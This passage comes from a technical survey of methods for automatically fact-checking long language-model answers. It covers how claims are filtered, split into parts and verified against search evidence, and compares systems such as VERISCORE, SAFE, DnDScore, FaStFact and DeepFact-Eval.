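VERISCORE avoids opinions but misses about a third of the sentences that need checking. Claimify balances the two better, partly because it can trim a sentence instead of keeping or dropping all of it. For example, when a sentence says an explosion can spin a neutron star to "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, Claimify removes "mind blowing" and keeps the number. It also asks the model three times whether a sentence has anything to check, and keeps the sentence only if at least two answers are yes.

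Claimify may have had an advantage, though, because one of its two developers was also an annotator and settled disagreements outside the practice rounds. The labels may therefore reflect the same idea of verifiability as Claimify's prompts.

The annotators also disagreed about which statements could be checked. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (which equals 1 when agreement is perfect), was only 0.44 in the first practice round. After they discussed their disagreements, it reached 0.72 in the main study, and 0.86 for sentences on which both annotators felt confident. Part of the difficulty is that a statement's meaning can depend on its context. The list item "Investing in renewable energy sources" is advice if the list gives steps that companies should take, but a claim if it describes what one company has done. A filter's window may be too short to include the line that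 introduces the list.

VERISCORE's strictness is even clearer in medical answers. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues had a language model rewrite 300 Reddit replies by doctors in a friendlier style. VERISCORE found nothing to check in 44 of the rewritten answers, while MedScore found at least one claim in every answer. On average, VERISCORE extracted 3.9 claims per answer, MedScore 13.6 and FActScore's method 28.6.

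Two annotators then judged the claims from three of the answers. They accepted 9 of VERISCORE's 10 claims, 28 of MedScore's 39 and 14 of the 75 from FActScore's method. Three answers are a very small sample, but the result fits Metropolitansky and Larson's finding that VERISCORE extracts good claims but misses many others.

The choice of filter strongly affects the final score. When GPT-4o judged the claims from its own knowledge, the same 300 answers scored 32% with FActScore's method, 70% with MedScore and 82% with VERISCORE. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues think VERISCORE's score is too high because it extracts so few claims. But extracting fewer claims raises the score only if the omitted claims would have scored lower than the rest. On a second set of answers, from Yahoo! users, VERISCORE again extracted far fewer claims than MedScore but gave a lower score, 78% against 82%. A filter that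 discards claims can therefore bias the score in either direction.

### Escaping the filter by writing vaguely

One objection to filtering is that it lets a model avoid scrutiny by being vague. Suppose a model makes ten claims about Curie and the evidence supports eight, for a score of 80%. A second model makes the same eight supported claims but replaces the two wrong ones with "Her later work was profound" and "Her life remains an inspiration". A strict filter drops both sentences, so the second model scores 100%. Making fewer errors deserves some credit, but the score doesn't show that two of the second model's sentences tell the reader almost nothing.

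Evaluators can make this visible by reporting how much text the filter removed. Useful figures include the share of sentences dropped, the number of claims per sentence and the share of answers with no claims. These figures are comparable only between models that answered the same prompts, because the amount of factual content depends heavily on the task. A low claim count can also mean that the filter is too strict, so evaluators should read a sample of the dropped sentences.

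Huang, DeLucia and colleagues could distinguish between the two explanations because human annotators had marked which passages in the Yahoo! answers gave causes, suggestions or other information. They measured what share of each method's claims followed from those passages, and gave a method a score of -1 whenever it found no claims in an answer that had such a passage. This penalty cut VERISCORE's result from 82% to 47%, but MedScore's only from 65% to 63%.

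Another option is to let vague praise through the filter and count it against the model when the evidence can't settle it. FactBench's evaluator does this, and on the hard prompts it gave Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model 68.6%, slightly below the 70.1% it gave a much smaller one. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found that the larger model used more words like "solid" and "well-known". For example, it called a guide to the Debian operating system "a solid foundation", and the evaluator left the claim undecided because the book's reviews were mixed. The smaller model called the same book a guidebook to Debian basics, which the evaluator marked as supported. However, the evidence contradicted a smaller share of the larger model's statements, so its lower score seems to be due more to its style than to factual errors.

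Neither approach catches a model whose claims become less precise but can still be checked. In an example that Liu and Wang use to prepare training data, a model answers a question about Chicago's Haymarket riot of 1886. It gives 40% confidence to the claim that police killed two demonstrators the day before, but 95% to the "safer" claim that they killed several. Their system drops claims with less than 80% confidence, so only the vaguer claim would reach the reader.

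That is reasonable here because, according to the example, sources disagree about the number. But the same rule would favor "several" whenever a model is unsure of a figure, even if the figure could be looked up in a reference book. Either wording counts as one claim, so the filter's statistics would be the same. An evaluator would notice the lost detail only by comparing the answer with a list of facts it should contain.

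## Splitting an answer into claims without changing its meaning

After filtering out statements that can't be checked, an evaluator divides the rest into claims, a step called decomposition. There is usually more than one correct way to divide a sentence, and the choice affects the score. For example, the false sentence "Curie won the 1910 Nobel Prize in Chemistry" scores zero out of one if treated as a single claim. Split into "Curie won a Nobel Prize", "Curie's prize was in Chemistry" and "Curie's prize dates from 1910", it scores two out of three. If the extractor words the last claim as "Curie won an award in 1910", the sentence scores three out of three, because the Royal Society of Arts gave Curie its Albert Medal that year.

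The effect is large in real answers too. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, used Wikipedia to grade the same answers by claim and by sentence. In GPT-4o's biographies, 79% of the claims were correct but only 53% of the sentences were. They left subjective claims out of the first figure but not the second, which explains part of the gap. Most of the gap probably comes from sentences with one error among several facts, since there were about five claims per sentence.

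### How a split goes wrong

*DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) tried several splitting methods on a sentence saying that the actor Liam Neeson first gained recognition in the mid-1990s for a starring role in *Schindler's List*, directed by Steven Spielberg. The methods produced lists of six to eight claims. Every list included the claim that *Schindler's List* is a film, and one added that "the mid-1990s refers to the years around 1995". None kept the word "first", the part most open to dispute, since Neeson had already starred in *Darkman* in 1990.

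Splitting an answer too finely also counts the same fact several times, as SAFE did with the remark about Longwood House. An answer containing only that remark and one false claim would score 50% if the remark counted once and 80% if it counted four times.

A claim can also lose a condition or an attribution. For example, a dataset of model answers contains a sentence about the sports scientist Ross Tucker's argument that the Central Governor Model, a theory of how the brain limits exercise, oversimplifies fatigue. Without the attribution, the claim becomes "The Central Governor Model oversimplifies fatigue." A fact-checker would check the original against Tucker's writings but the shortened version against research on fatigue, and could easily reach a different verdict.

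The connection between two facts is especially easy to lose. To check whether the karate title "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation, a verifier may find a record of the title and articles praising his skill, and mark both the title and the reputation as supported. But neither the record nor the articles show that the title strengthened his reputation, which he might have owed to other fights. If the extractor outputs only those two claims, the sentence scores 100% although nobody has checked its main point. A better list includes the link as a separate claim, which stays unsettled until a source supports it.

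### Making each claim understandable alone

Unresolved pronouns are the simplest problem to repair. Decontextualization replaces "she" with a name and adds whatever else a reader needs to understand the claim without the surrounding text. In Wanner and colleagues' examples, the verifier rejected "She has appeared in several television series" but accepted the same claim about Susan Sarandon. In another case, it accepted "She wrote for the school's newspaper" but rejected the version that named the journalist Nikole Hannah-Jones and Wesleyan University.

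However, the added words can be wrong. One extractor expanded a claim that the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera "began his wrestling career" by adding a different wrestler's real name. The verifier then rejected the whole claim, although the original part was true. Expanded claims also overlap more, because several of them repeat the same background information.

DnDScore avoids some of this by keeping two versions of each claim. One language model call produces a list of short claims and a matching list of expanded ones. The verifier sees the evidence and both versions, but judges only the short claim and uses the expanded one to understand it. In the wrestling example, it accepted the short claim despite the wrong name. If the wrong name came from the answer itself, the verifier would have to catch it when judging a separate claim.

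Wanner and colleagues tested these methods on biographies by 12 language models from the FActScore experiments. With plain splitting and FActScore's verifier, the average score was 33%. Expanding each claim after splitting raised it to 46%. With DnDScore, the score ranged from 42% to 62%, depending on how they produced the claims and the context. When they kept the short claims the same and only added context, 17% of the verdicts changed, nearly all from unsupported to supported.

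Many of these changes were probably corrections, since a verifier is unlikely to match "she" to the right evidence. But Wanner and colleagues give only examples of the changes and do not compare the verdicts with human labels, so the higher scores could partly reflect a more lenient verifier. Repeated claims can also raise scores. When Wanner and colleagues expanded sentences before splitting them, the average score from FActScore's verifier was 45%, which fell to 41% after a filter removed repeated and trivial claims.

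Sometimes the text doesn't show what a word refers to. Suppose an answer says "Curie's daughter shared the 1935 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with her husband." Grammatically, "her" could mean the daughter or Curie, and a careless extractor might insert Pierre Curie, who died in 1906. (The daughter, Irène, shared the prize with her own husband, Frédéric Joliot.)

Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's extractor, has a separate stage that checks selected sentences for ambiguity before claims are extracted. If the context doesn't make one reading clear, Claimify leaves the sentence out, which prevents the extractor's misreading from being counted as the model's error. But an ambiguous sentence can still mislead a reader, so evaluators should report how many sentences this stage removes.

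### Restoring conditions and links

Claims can still be incomplete after names are filled in. *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from answers to 14 real user prompts. Four annotators judged 12.7% of the claims incomplete. Of the incomplete claims, 51% had lost a condition, 38% contained an unclear reference and 6% lacked one side of a comparison. For example, SAFE extracted "The price of gold could drop by 20-50% or more" but left out the condition that demand for gold jewelry disappears. Each answer also had an average of 1.24 links of time, cause or condition that no claim covered.

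VERIFACT starts from SAFE's list and adds two repair steps. In the first, three language models look for incomplete claims and explain what is missing. A program also finds words in the answer that no claim covers, and the models decide whether those words express a missing link. In the second, a model rewrites the incomplete claims and writes a new claim for each missing link. These steps restore the condition in the gold claim. For a sentence like the one about Norris, they should add a claim about the effect of the title.

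VERIFACT treats a claim as faulty if any of the three models flags it. Individually, the models agreed only weakly with the human annotators, but together they caught 89% of the incomplete claims and 85% of the missing links. Liu and colleagues accept the extra false alarms because rewriting a claim that was already complete usually leaves it correct.

They then compared extractors on answers chosen because SAFE often made these mistakes there, so the error rates are higher than in the first sample. VERIFY is FactBench's evaluator.

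| Extractor | Incomplete claims | Missing links per answer | Human-written claims covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.4% | 0.86 | 60.0% |
| SAFE | 56.7% | 1.22 | 77.5% |
| VERIFY | 43.4% | 0.51 | 78.7% |
| VERIFACT | 22.5% | 0.76 | 87.1% |
| VERIFACT without GPT-4o | 26.3% | 0.76 | 86.4% |

GPT-4o graded these results and was also one of VERIFACT's three models, so the grading may have favored VERIFACT. But the version without GPT-4o did nearly as well, so any such bias explains little of the improvement. VERIFY missed the fewest links because it extracts fewer, longer claims. Splitting less therefore also preserves links, but it is harder to tell which part of a long claim is wrong.

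When people corrected the incomplete claims by hand, 24.9% of the corrected claims got a different verdict. Far fewer claims were supported, and more were contradicted. But in the biographies Wanner and colleagues studied, missing context mostly made claims look unsupported. Losing a name can therefore lower the score and losing a condition can raise it, but an evaluator can't assume that these errors cancel out.

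### Matching the claims to the verifier

The best claim size also depends on the verifier. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, define a claim's "atomicity" as

atomicity = log₂(number of facts in the claim)

so a claim with one fact has an atomicity of 0, one with two facts has 1, and one with four has 2. They measured a verifier's confidence as the difference between the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false". With retrieved evidence, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was most confident about single facts, while a smaller model trained for fact-checking was most confident about claims with four facts.

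DyDecomp uses a small network to choose, based on the current list of claims, whether to split the next claim in two or leave it alone. During training, the network is rewarded when the verifier is more confident about the new claims than about the old one. Splitting continues until the network leaves every claim as it is.

On claims of two and four facts, DyDecomp raised verifier confidence by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy rose by 0.12 on text from PerplexityAI, but there was no similar gain on text from ChatGPT. For ChatGPT claims with four facts, a verifier with retrieved evidence was right 65% of the time with DyDecomp and 84% with FActScore's splitting method, although it was slightly more confident with DyDecomp. Choosing claim size by confidence is therefore risky, because a verifier can become more confident in a wrong verdict. Lu and colleagues acknowledge the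 problem and attribute it to weak verifiers.

Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, found another weakness in DyDecomp when they ran it on long answers from Microsoft Copilot. Using DyDecomp's claims, the verifier recognized 94% of the supported answers but only 8% of the unsupported ones. DyDecomp had split the answers very little, and a search for a large claim mostly returns evidence for the parts that are true.

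Their own extractor aims to meet five criteria:

- Each claim has a size that suits the verifier.
- Evidence could show each claim to be true or false.
- The original sentence entails each claim.
- Together, the claims cover every checkable fact in the sentence.
- Each claim makes sense alone.

The extractor follows four steps in a single model call. It finds the checkable part of the sentence, then rewrites that part to stand alone or reports that it can't. Next it lists relationships such as cause, time, comparison, attribution and negation, and finally it writes claims that preserve them. Listing the relationships before splitting makes the extractor less likely to miss a word like "solidified".

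Magomere and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on examples written by a much larger model. They then rewarded it for correct formatting, for helping the verifier reach the right verdict, and for scoring well on a checklist. A claim gets no credit on the checklist unless it is one complete, checkable statement. If it is, 40% of the credit depends on whether someone could find the right evidence from the claim alone, 30% on whether it names people, events and relationships explicitly, 15% on whether it keeps the necessary conditions and other qualifiers, and 15% on whether it adds nothing new.

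The table shows average results across six test settings. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to performance on supported and unsupported text.

| Extractor | Macro-F1 | Claims per input |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 65.5% | 22.9 |
| DyDecomp | 65.9% | 1.7 |
| VERISCORE | 69.8% | 8.3 |
| Distill and Align | 71.8% | 8.1 |

Both extremes did worse than the two methods in the middle. The new extractor's lead over VERISCORE is small, and other methods did better on the two datasets that label whole answers. The checklist seems to matter, because a model rewarded only for formatting and for helping the verifier produced fewer claims and did worse than the untrained model on one of those two datasets. Annotators who judged the methods' claims for 429 sentences found that FActScore's lists covered the facts well but almost always contained repeats.

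### Keeping sentences whole

*ElementCheck*, released in August 2026, avoids most of these repairs by splitting only sentences that look complicated. It first drops uncheckable sentences and opinions and replaces pronouns with names, but otherwise changes the text as little as possible. A language model then lists the people, things, dates and quantities in each sentence and notes which pairs the sentence explicitly links. Each item becomes a point in a graph, and each link becomes a line between two points. The lines have no labels because the verifier always sees the full sentence too.

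What happens next depends on the graph's diameter, which is the number of links on the shortest route between the two items that are furthest apart. Consider the invented sentence "Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering polonium." A likely graph connects 1911 to the prize, the prize to Curie, and Curie to polonium, which gives a diameter of 3. If the sentence adds that polonium was named after Poland, the route from 1911 to Poland has four links, so the diameter is 4.

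ElementCheck searches the web with the full sentence. If the graph is connected and its diameter is at most 3, the verifier gives one verdict on the whole sentence. Otherwise, it judges each linked pair in turn. The sentence counts as contradicted if any pair is contradicted, and as supported if all the pairs are supported.

If some pairs are unsettled and none is contradicted, ElementCheck groups the unsettled pairs that belong together and writes a fuller claim for each group. It then runs a new search for each claim and checks it again. In the longer Curie sentence, it might search again only for the origin of polonium's name. The sentence remains unsettled if the second search finds no contradiction but still leaves part of the sentence unsupported.

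About 37% of the sentences were processed piecewise, most of them because their graphs were disconnected. Only 8% exceeded the diameter threshold, so its exact value matters little, and thresholds from 2 to 5 gave similar results.

The main test used 5,020 sentences from 380 model answers, with labels based on human verdicts on the claims in each sentence. Each method's score was its balanced accuracy multiplied by the share of sentences for which it gave a verdict. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy for each verdict, so that the many supported sentences don't dominate. ElementCheck had the highest average score across this set and two scientific ones with each of five underlying models. With Qwen3-235B, for example, it scored 65.9%, compared with 54.1% for VERISCORE.

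Part of this lead comes from covering more sentences. On the 2,468 sentences that both methods covered, ElementCheck and VERISCORE were about equally good at separating supported from unsupported sentences (73.8% and 74.4%). When the methods also had to distinguish contradicted from unsettled sentences, ElementCheck scored 57.1% and VERISCORE 51.8%. ElementCheck also used fewer model calls per answer, 26 compared with 45.

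The second search seems to matter more than the graph. With the graph rule switched off, rechecking raised balanced accuracy from 55% to 70%, while retrieving twice as many search results did not help. In another test, the developers checked the same number of sentences piece by piece but chose them by length, by number of items or at random. The graph rule beat these alternatives by less than one percentage point. Its main benefit is that it cut the share of sentences that needed rechecking from 59% to 21% without lowering accuracy.

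These results don't show that whole sentences beat carefully split claims. When the developers ran DnDScore and VERIFACT on the same sentences with GPT-4o-mini, both scored about 69% on the two-way test, as did ElementCheck. On the three-way test, DnDScore scored 54.1%, VERIFACT 51.5% and ElementCheck 51.1%. Even with GPT-5.1, ElementCheck correctly labeled only about a quarter of the contradicted sentences.

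Judging a whole sentence at once also loses detail. One sentence in the test set says that rinsing the mouth with a sugar solution delays fatigue, that the cyclist Chris Froome used this method in 2015, and that the runner Paula Radcliffe used caffeine gels in 2003. Annotators found support for the first claim but not for the other two. A single verdict of "unsettled" would give the answer no credit for the supported claim.

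Splitting works well when the text is simple. Bouchard and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash split biographies and short factual answers about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Two of the researchers then checked 410 claims from 15 answers and found that 409 were faithful to the answer and 397 were understandable alone. Gemini had missed only three claims. These answers are mostly plain statements, with few conditions like those SAFE lost in the answer about gold.

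Smaller units also made grading more consistent. Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o regrade samples that Gemini 2.5 Flash had already graded. The two models agreed on 89% to 92% of the claims, depending on which model had written the answers, but on only 82% to 85% of the sentences. One likely reason is that a sentence can be partly right and partly wrong.

### Choosing a claim size and auditing the extractor

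For biographies and similar text, an evaluator can start with single facts. Explanations, advice and arguments need larger claims. A reasonable default is the smallest statement that keeps its subject, date, conditions and source, with a separate claim for each causal link. The following procedure tests whether that default works:

1. Collect about 30 answers to the kinds of questions the evaluation will use. Include long sentences, comparisons, conditions and reported opinions. Have two people split a few answers independently, and discuss the differences until they can write down a rule.
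2. Have people label a set of sentences as supported, contradicted or unsettled. Run the verifier on whole sentences, on claims of the default size and on finer claims. To compare the sizes fairly, combine the claim verdicts into one verdict per sentence. Choose the size with the best accuracy across all three labels, and ignore the verifier's confidence.
3. Check each extracted claim against its source. The sentence should entail the claim, and a stranger should be able to understand it. Then read each sentence again to find missing facts, lost links and repeats. Even if 300 claims contain no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 1%, or higher if the claims come from only a few answers.
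4. Correct the faulty claims by hand and run the verifier on them again. If many verdicts change, fix the extractor before comparing any models. If few change, the remaining errors probably have little effect on the score.
5. Publish the number of claims per sentence and the error rates from the audit next to the score. Audit more than one run, since the list of claims can vary between runs, and repeat the audit whenever the extraction model or the type of question changes.

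## Finding evidence and reaching a verdict

Once an evaluator has a list of claims, it needs outside knowledge to check them against. Most systems get this from a search engine, so the verifier has only what the search returns. It can mark a true claim as unsupported if the search misses the right page, the system reads only a sentence or two of that page, the fact is spread over several documents, or the verifier requires wording that the source doesn't use. Each of these failures lowers a model's score just as a false claim would.

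### How SAFE searches

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) appeared in 2024, and two years later Fan and colleagues noted that most work on long answers still used it. A language model first splits the answer into short facts. A second model call rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone, and a third decides whether the fact is relevant to the question. SAFE drops those that aren't.

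For each remaining fact, the model writes a Google query, reads the results and uses them to write the next query, for up to five searches. To check whether the 1911 prize secured Curie's reputation abroad, it might first search for the prize and her international reputation. If the results only described the prize, it could then look for accounts of her fame before 1911. After the last search, the model reasons through all the results and decides whether they support the fact. VERISCORE searches only once, using the claim itself as the query.

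These extra steps are expensive. Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FaStfact*, count the operations for an answer with N sentences and M claims, where q is the number of searches per claim:

SAFE's model calls = N + (3 + q) × M

For an answer with 14 sentences and 23 claims, a method that runs five searches per claim makes 198 model calls and 115 searches, while VERISCORE makes 37 model calls and 23 searches.

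The relevance check can also remove claims that matter. Wan and colleagues found that, in an answer about two types of knowledge, SAFE had discarded the definition of one. Song and colleagues noticed the same problem and point out that SAFE's developers had tested it only on FActScore's biographies. The people who labeled those biographies worked from Wikipedia, while SAFE searched the web, so their verdicts could differ without either making a mistake.

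### What snippets leave out

SAFE and VERISCORE search Google through a service called Serper, which returns each result's title, link and a short extract (a snippet). They don't open the pages themselves. The snippets that Wan and colleagues collected averaged 24 words and often broke off mid-sentence, while the full pages averaged about 7,050 words.

A search snippet is often enough to check the kind of fact an encyclopedia would state. For example, Song and colleagues examined the claim that Indigenous women in Australia "were not fully enfranchised until much later". A snippet gave the year as 1962, six decades after other women could vote. But many results don't help. When annotators rated the results for 320 claims, the first result supported or contradicted the claim 36% of the time, and the last one only 13%.

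Evidence deep inside a document is easy to miss. Wan and colleagues give the example of a claim that the global smartphone market grew 27% annually from 2010 to 2015. VERISCORE's snippets contained growth figures for other years, single quarters and the United States, so it found too little evidence for a verdict. One of the full pages had a table of yearly sales, which rose from 297 million phones in 2010 to 1,424 million in 2015. Wan and colleagues' own system used this table to correctly reject the claim.

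The system's verdict was correct, but its reasoning was weak. It rejected the claim because growth varied from 59% in the first year to 14% in the last. But "27% annually" could describe an average, and yearly growth can vary around an average. The claim is still false on that reading, because compound growth averaged about 37% a year. A verifier can therefore find the right table and still use it improperly.

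Checking some claims requires combining facts. Song and colleagues discuss the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers "in the form of stuffed animals before the Meiji era", which began in 1868. VERISCORE marked it as unsupported because no search result mentioned both stuffed tigers and the Meiji era. But a source could support the claim without naming the era. For example, a museum catalog might describe a stuffed tiger on display in Edo in 1820, though the search snippet would need to include the date for a reader to make the connection.

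To check other claims, a reader would have to draw conclusions from many documents, and careful people might still disagree. For example, an answer about the American general George Marshall stated that his "leadership and strategic acumen" ensured that a field maneuver in the Philippines went flawlessly. Another answer stated that Germany was maintaining its competitive edge. Song and colleagues examined 40 unsupported claims and found no direct contradictions in the search results. They concluded that their system often couldn't show whether an unsupported claim was invented.

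Fan and colleagues warn that an ambiguously worded snippet may also seem to confirm a claim that the full page would not. For instance, a shortened extract might read "Curie ... Nobel Prize in Physics ... 1911", which a careless verifier could take as support for the false claim that she won the physics prize in 1911.

### Making the check cheaper

A fact-checking system can save money by searching only when the model is unsure. In FaStFact, Wan and colleagues' system, the model that extracts the claims also labels each one without searching, as "supported", "non-supported", "irrelevant", or something more cautious such as "likely supported" or "unsure". FaStFact skips the search only if the model assigns one of the three firm labels with a probability above a set threshold. It would probably skip the search for the claim about Curie's chemistry prize, but it should still search for the one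 about her private remark to a friend.

For the remaining claims, FaStFact downloads the full pages and splits them into passages. It ranks the passages by the words they share with the claim, giving more weight to rare words, and passes the top-ranked ones to the verifier. This let it find the table of smartphone sales without having the verifier process every full page.

The pre-check settled about two-thirds of the claims in GPT-4o's answers. The share was 85% for LongFact's well-documented topics but 53% for biographies. When all three systems used the same underlying model, FaStFact processed about 5,600 tokens (pieces of words) per answer, compared with 22,800 for VERISCORE and 49,600 for SAFE.

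To test FaStFact's accuracy, ten annotators reviewed its claims and verdicts for 400 answers. They agreed with 93% of its verdicts when the choice was between supported, unsupported and irrelevant. Agreement fell to 85% when they also had to distinguish refuted claims from those with missing or conflicting evidence, and was only 69% for biographies. FaStFact's scores, which combine factual precision with a measure of how many claims an answer contains, were also too high for biographies, averaging 0.68 compared with the annotators' 0.52. One possible reason is that the model relied too readily on its memory when judging claims about little-known people.

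The annotators started from FaStFact's own output, which probably made them more likely to agree with it, so the comparison with other systems somewhat favors FaStFact. Its score was within 0.012 of the human score, while VERISCORE's was 0.107 too high and SAFE's was 0.168 too high. Snippets often cause verifiers to reject true claims, which lowers scores, but trivial and repeated claims may have pushed these two scores up. A high score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the retrieval is working.

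The annotators' labels also suggest that better evidence settles many claims. They could read full pages and run their own searches, and they marked about 8% of claims as refuted and 10% as lacking evidence or having mixed evidence. Song and colleagues' annotators, who had only search results, marked 3% as contradicted and 42% as inconclusive. The two studies used different answers, so evidence explains only part of the difference.

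VERIFASTSCORE, the trained model from Rajendhran and colleagues, saves time in another way. It still uses search snippets but replaces dozens of model calls with one. Before extracting any claims, the system searches Google with each sentence of the answer and pools the snippets, about 186 for a typical answer. An 8-billion-parameter model then reads the answer and the snippets and lists claims with verdicts.

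This made the whole process 6.6 times faster. VERIFASTSCORE's scores had a correlation with VERISCORE's of 0.80 for individual answers, where 1 would be perfect, and 0.94 for whole models' average scores. GPT-4o, given only a few examples of the task, reached 0.33 on individual answers, so the training made a large difference.

Agreement on individual claims was lower. VERIFASTSCORE gave the same verdict as VERISCORE on 66% of VERISCORE's claims, gave a different verdict on 18%, and missed 15%. This was partly because their evidence differed, since only 17% of the pages VERISCORE found also turned up in the sentence searches. VERIFASTSCORE is therefore better suited to ranking models than to identifying which sentence is wrong. Because it was trained to imitate VERISCORE, it will also tend to reject true claims for the same reasons.

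A third way to save is to reuse evidence. *EAVer* condenses its search results into short notes and can reuse them for later claims about the same person or event. An answer with ten claims about Curie may then need only a few searches. But if the first notes leave out a date or a condition, the omission could affect several verdicts.

### Opening the cited source

The judge in HalluHard, Fan and colleagues' benchmark of answers with citations, reads the documents themselves. For each claim, a language model plans a search and gets up to five results. It then opens the most useful ones, usually no more than two web pages and one PDF. The system splits their text into blocks and passes on the blocks closest in meaning to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.

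The model then checks whether it has enough evidence. If not, it writes a better query and tries again, up to five times. An easy claim may need only one search, while a detail from a physics paper may need several. If the judge still can't reach a verdict, it passes the claim to a model that can browse the web more freely.

To test this design, two postgraduate students labeled about 120 claims in ten answers to research questions. The work took around ten hours because they had to understand the papers first. The table shows how often the students agreed with each other, and how often each automatic judge agreed with the labels the students settled on together. The OpenAI judge is a language model with web search.

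| Comparison | Does the cited source exist as described? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One student and the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| SAFE and the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| OpenAI judge and the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| HalluHard's judge and the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |

Snippets are enough to show that a paper exists, since titles and authors appear all over the web, but they are less useful for showing what the paper contains. In one example, an answer cited a review of leptoquarks, which are hypothetical particles, for a claim about how they could affect a rare type of particle decay. SAFE found only general descriptions of the review and rejected the claim. HalluHard's judge opened the review and found the relevant passage.

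However, the test is small, and the gap between SAFE and HalluHard's judge on whether the source supports the claim is only about seven claims. Fan and colleagues also found that missing text explained only half of the cases where their judge was right and SAFE was wrong. The rest were due to differences in how strictly the judges compared the claim with the source.

For example, one answer cited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck for the idea that teachers should help students see struggle as part of learning, and added sample questions a physics teacher could ask. HalluHard's judge rejected the claim because the questions weren't in the book. The OpenAI judge treated the questions as illustrations and accepted the claim, which matched the students' label.

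In a separate check of legal claims, HalluHard's judge was too lenient in one case, accepting a claim that a court opinion set out a general rule about puns in trademarks. A human reviewer rejected the claim because the rule went beyond what the opinion stated. The two students who labeled the research claims had disagreed over the same kind of question. One wanted the claim's specific terms to appear in the source, while the other accepted the same idea in different words.

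To settle such disagreements, evaluators need a written rule on how far a claim may go beyond its source, with examples of paraphrases, illustrations and generalizations. More text won't settle them, and without a rule, scores can change with the judge even when the evidence stays the same.

### Checking research reports

Research reports written by AI agents have been the hardest to fact-check so far. Their sentences often combine findings from several papers, and even when a checker finds the right paper, the key detail may be deep in its methods section. Huang and colleagues built DeepFact-Eval to check these reports by alternating between broad searches and detailed questions.

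DeepFact-Eval first reads the whole report to work out what the sentence means in context. Then it writes up to five search queries, retrieves documents, and has a cheaper model summarize each one. Because a summary can leave out the detail that matters, it also asks specific questions about each document. If there still isn't enough evidence, it runs one more round before giving a verdict and an explanation.

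One sentence in Huang and colleagues' benchmark shows why the detailed questions matter. The original report described a study of 245 Duolingo learners in which "grit" was one of several factors associated with better listening scores. They changed the sentence to say that grit was the primary factor and that motivation and age had little influence. A summary of the study would probably mention grit and listening, so the altered sentence would look supported. To catch the error, a verifier has to ask what the study found about motivation and age.

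Huang and colleagues compared several verifiers on 621 sentences from 15 reports, using GPT-4.1 as the base model for each. They counted both contradicted and unsettled sentences as unsupported. They adapted GPT-Researcher, an agent for general online research, to check claims. The cost of VERISCORE and SAFE was negligible.

| Verifier | Accuracy | Supported sentences it recognized | "Supported" verdicts that were right | Cost per sentence |
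|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERISCORE | 52.5% | 37.0% | 71.9% | Negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | 76.3% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | 66.7% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten sentences at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | 76.4% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | 85.7% | $1.16 |

About 60% of the sentences were supported, so a program that marked every sentence as supported would have been more accurate than either VERISCORE or SAFE.

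The two snippet-based systems, VERISCORE and SAFE, rejected around 60% of the supported sentences because they tend to label a claim unsupported when a search finds no direct statement of it. The research agent, GPT-Researcher, made the opposite error. It accepted almost every supported sentence, but the published figures imply that it also accepted roughly three-quarters of the unsupported ones. It often treated a document on the same topic as proof. With a larger search budget, the cost rose to $0.28 per sentence and accuracy fell to 68.3%.

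By the same calculation, SAFE and DeepFact-Eval each accepted roughly a fifth of the unsupported sentences, so DeepFact-Eval's advantage comes almost entirely from recognizing more true sentences. Someone who mainly wants to catch false claims would gain much less from switching to DeepFact-Eval than they might expect from the accuracy figures.

The comparison also put VERISCORE and SAFE at a disadvantage. Both systems split a sentence into claims, and Huang and colleagues counted the whole sentence as unsupported if any one claim was unsupported. If a checker recognizes 85% of true claims and its errors are independent, it would accept a sentence with five true claims only 44% of the time. DeepFact-Eval gives a single verdict on the whole sentence, so its errors don't compound in this way.

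The labels may have favored DeepFact-Eval too, since experts revised them while reviewing its verdicts. Results on older datasets provide a check, because DeepFact-Eval had no part in their labels. It agreed with about 85% of the labels in a set of scientific claims, though this test was easier because it left out claims without enough evidence. It agreed with 82% in a set of claims from chatbot answers, but only 55% in a third set, in which experts had rated sentences from chatbot answers. Many of the disagreements in the third set may be due to faulty labels.

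The search method seems to matter more than the base model. With Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, DeepFact-Eval was right 72.5% of the time, which was well ahead of SAFE with GPT-4.1. With GPT-5, it reached 87.2%. Newer models would probably do even better, but they can't use evidence that the search doesn't retrieve.

At $1.16 per sentence, checking a report with 300 factual sentences would cost about $350. Checking ten related sentences together cuts that to about $63 but lowers accuracy by seven percentage points. A sensible compromise is to check everything in groups first, then individually recheck the most important sentences and those with an uncertain first verdict. Full-text search can still fail however much is spent, because relevant pages may be behind a paywall and some questions have no answer in the existing literature.

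### Reaching the verdict

Even with the right evidence, a verifier can treat a claim as refuted just because the evidence doesn't mention it. If a biography of Curie never mentions a private remark to a friend, a language model may conclude that she never made one. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that has a language model write an encyclopedia from memory, allows its verifier to mark a claim as refuted only if the evidence explicitly states something incompatible with it. A source that gives a company's founding year as 1920 refutes the claim that it dates from 1850. If the source gives no date, the verdict must be "insufficient". According to *LLMpedia*, a verifier without this rule marks too many claims as refuted.

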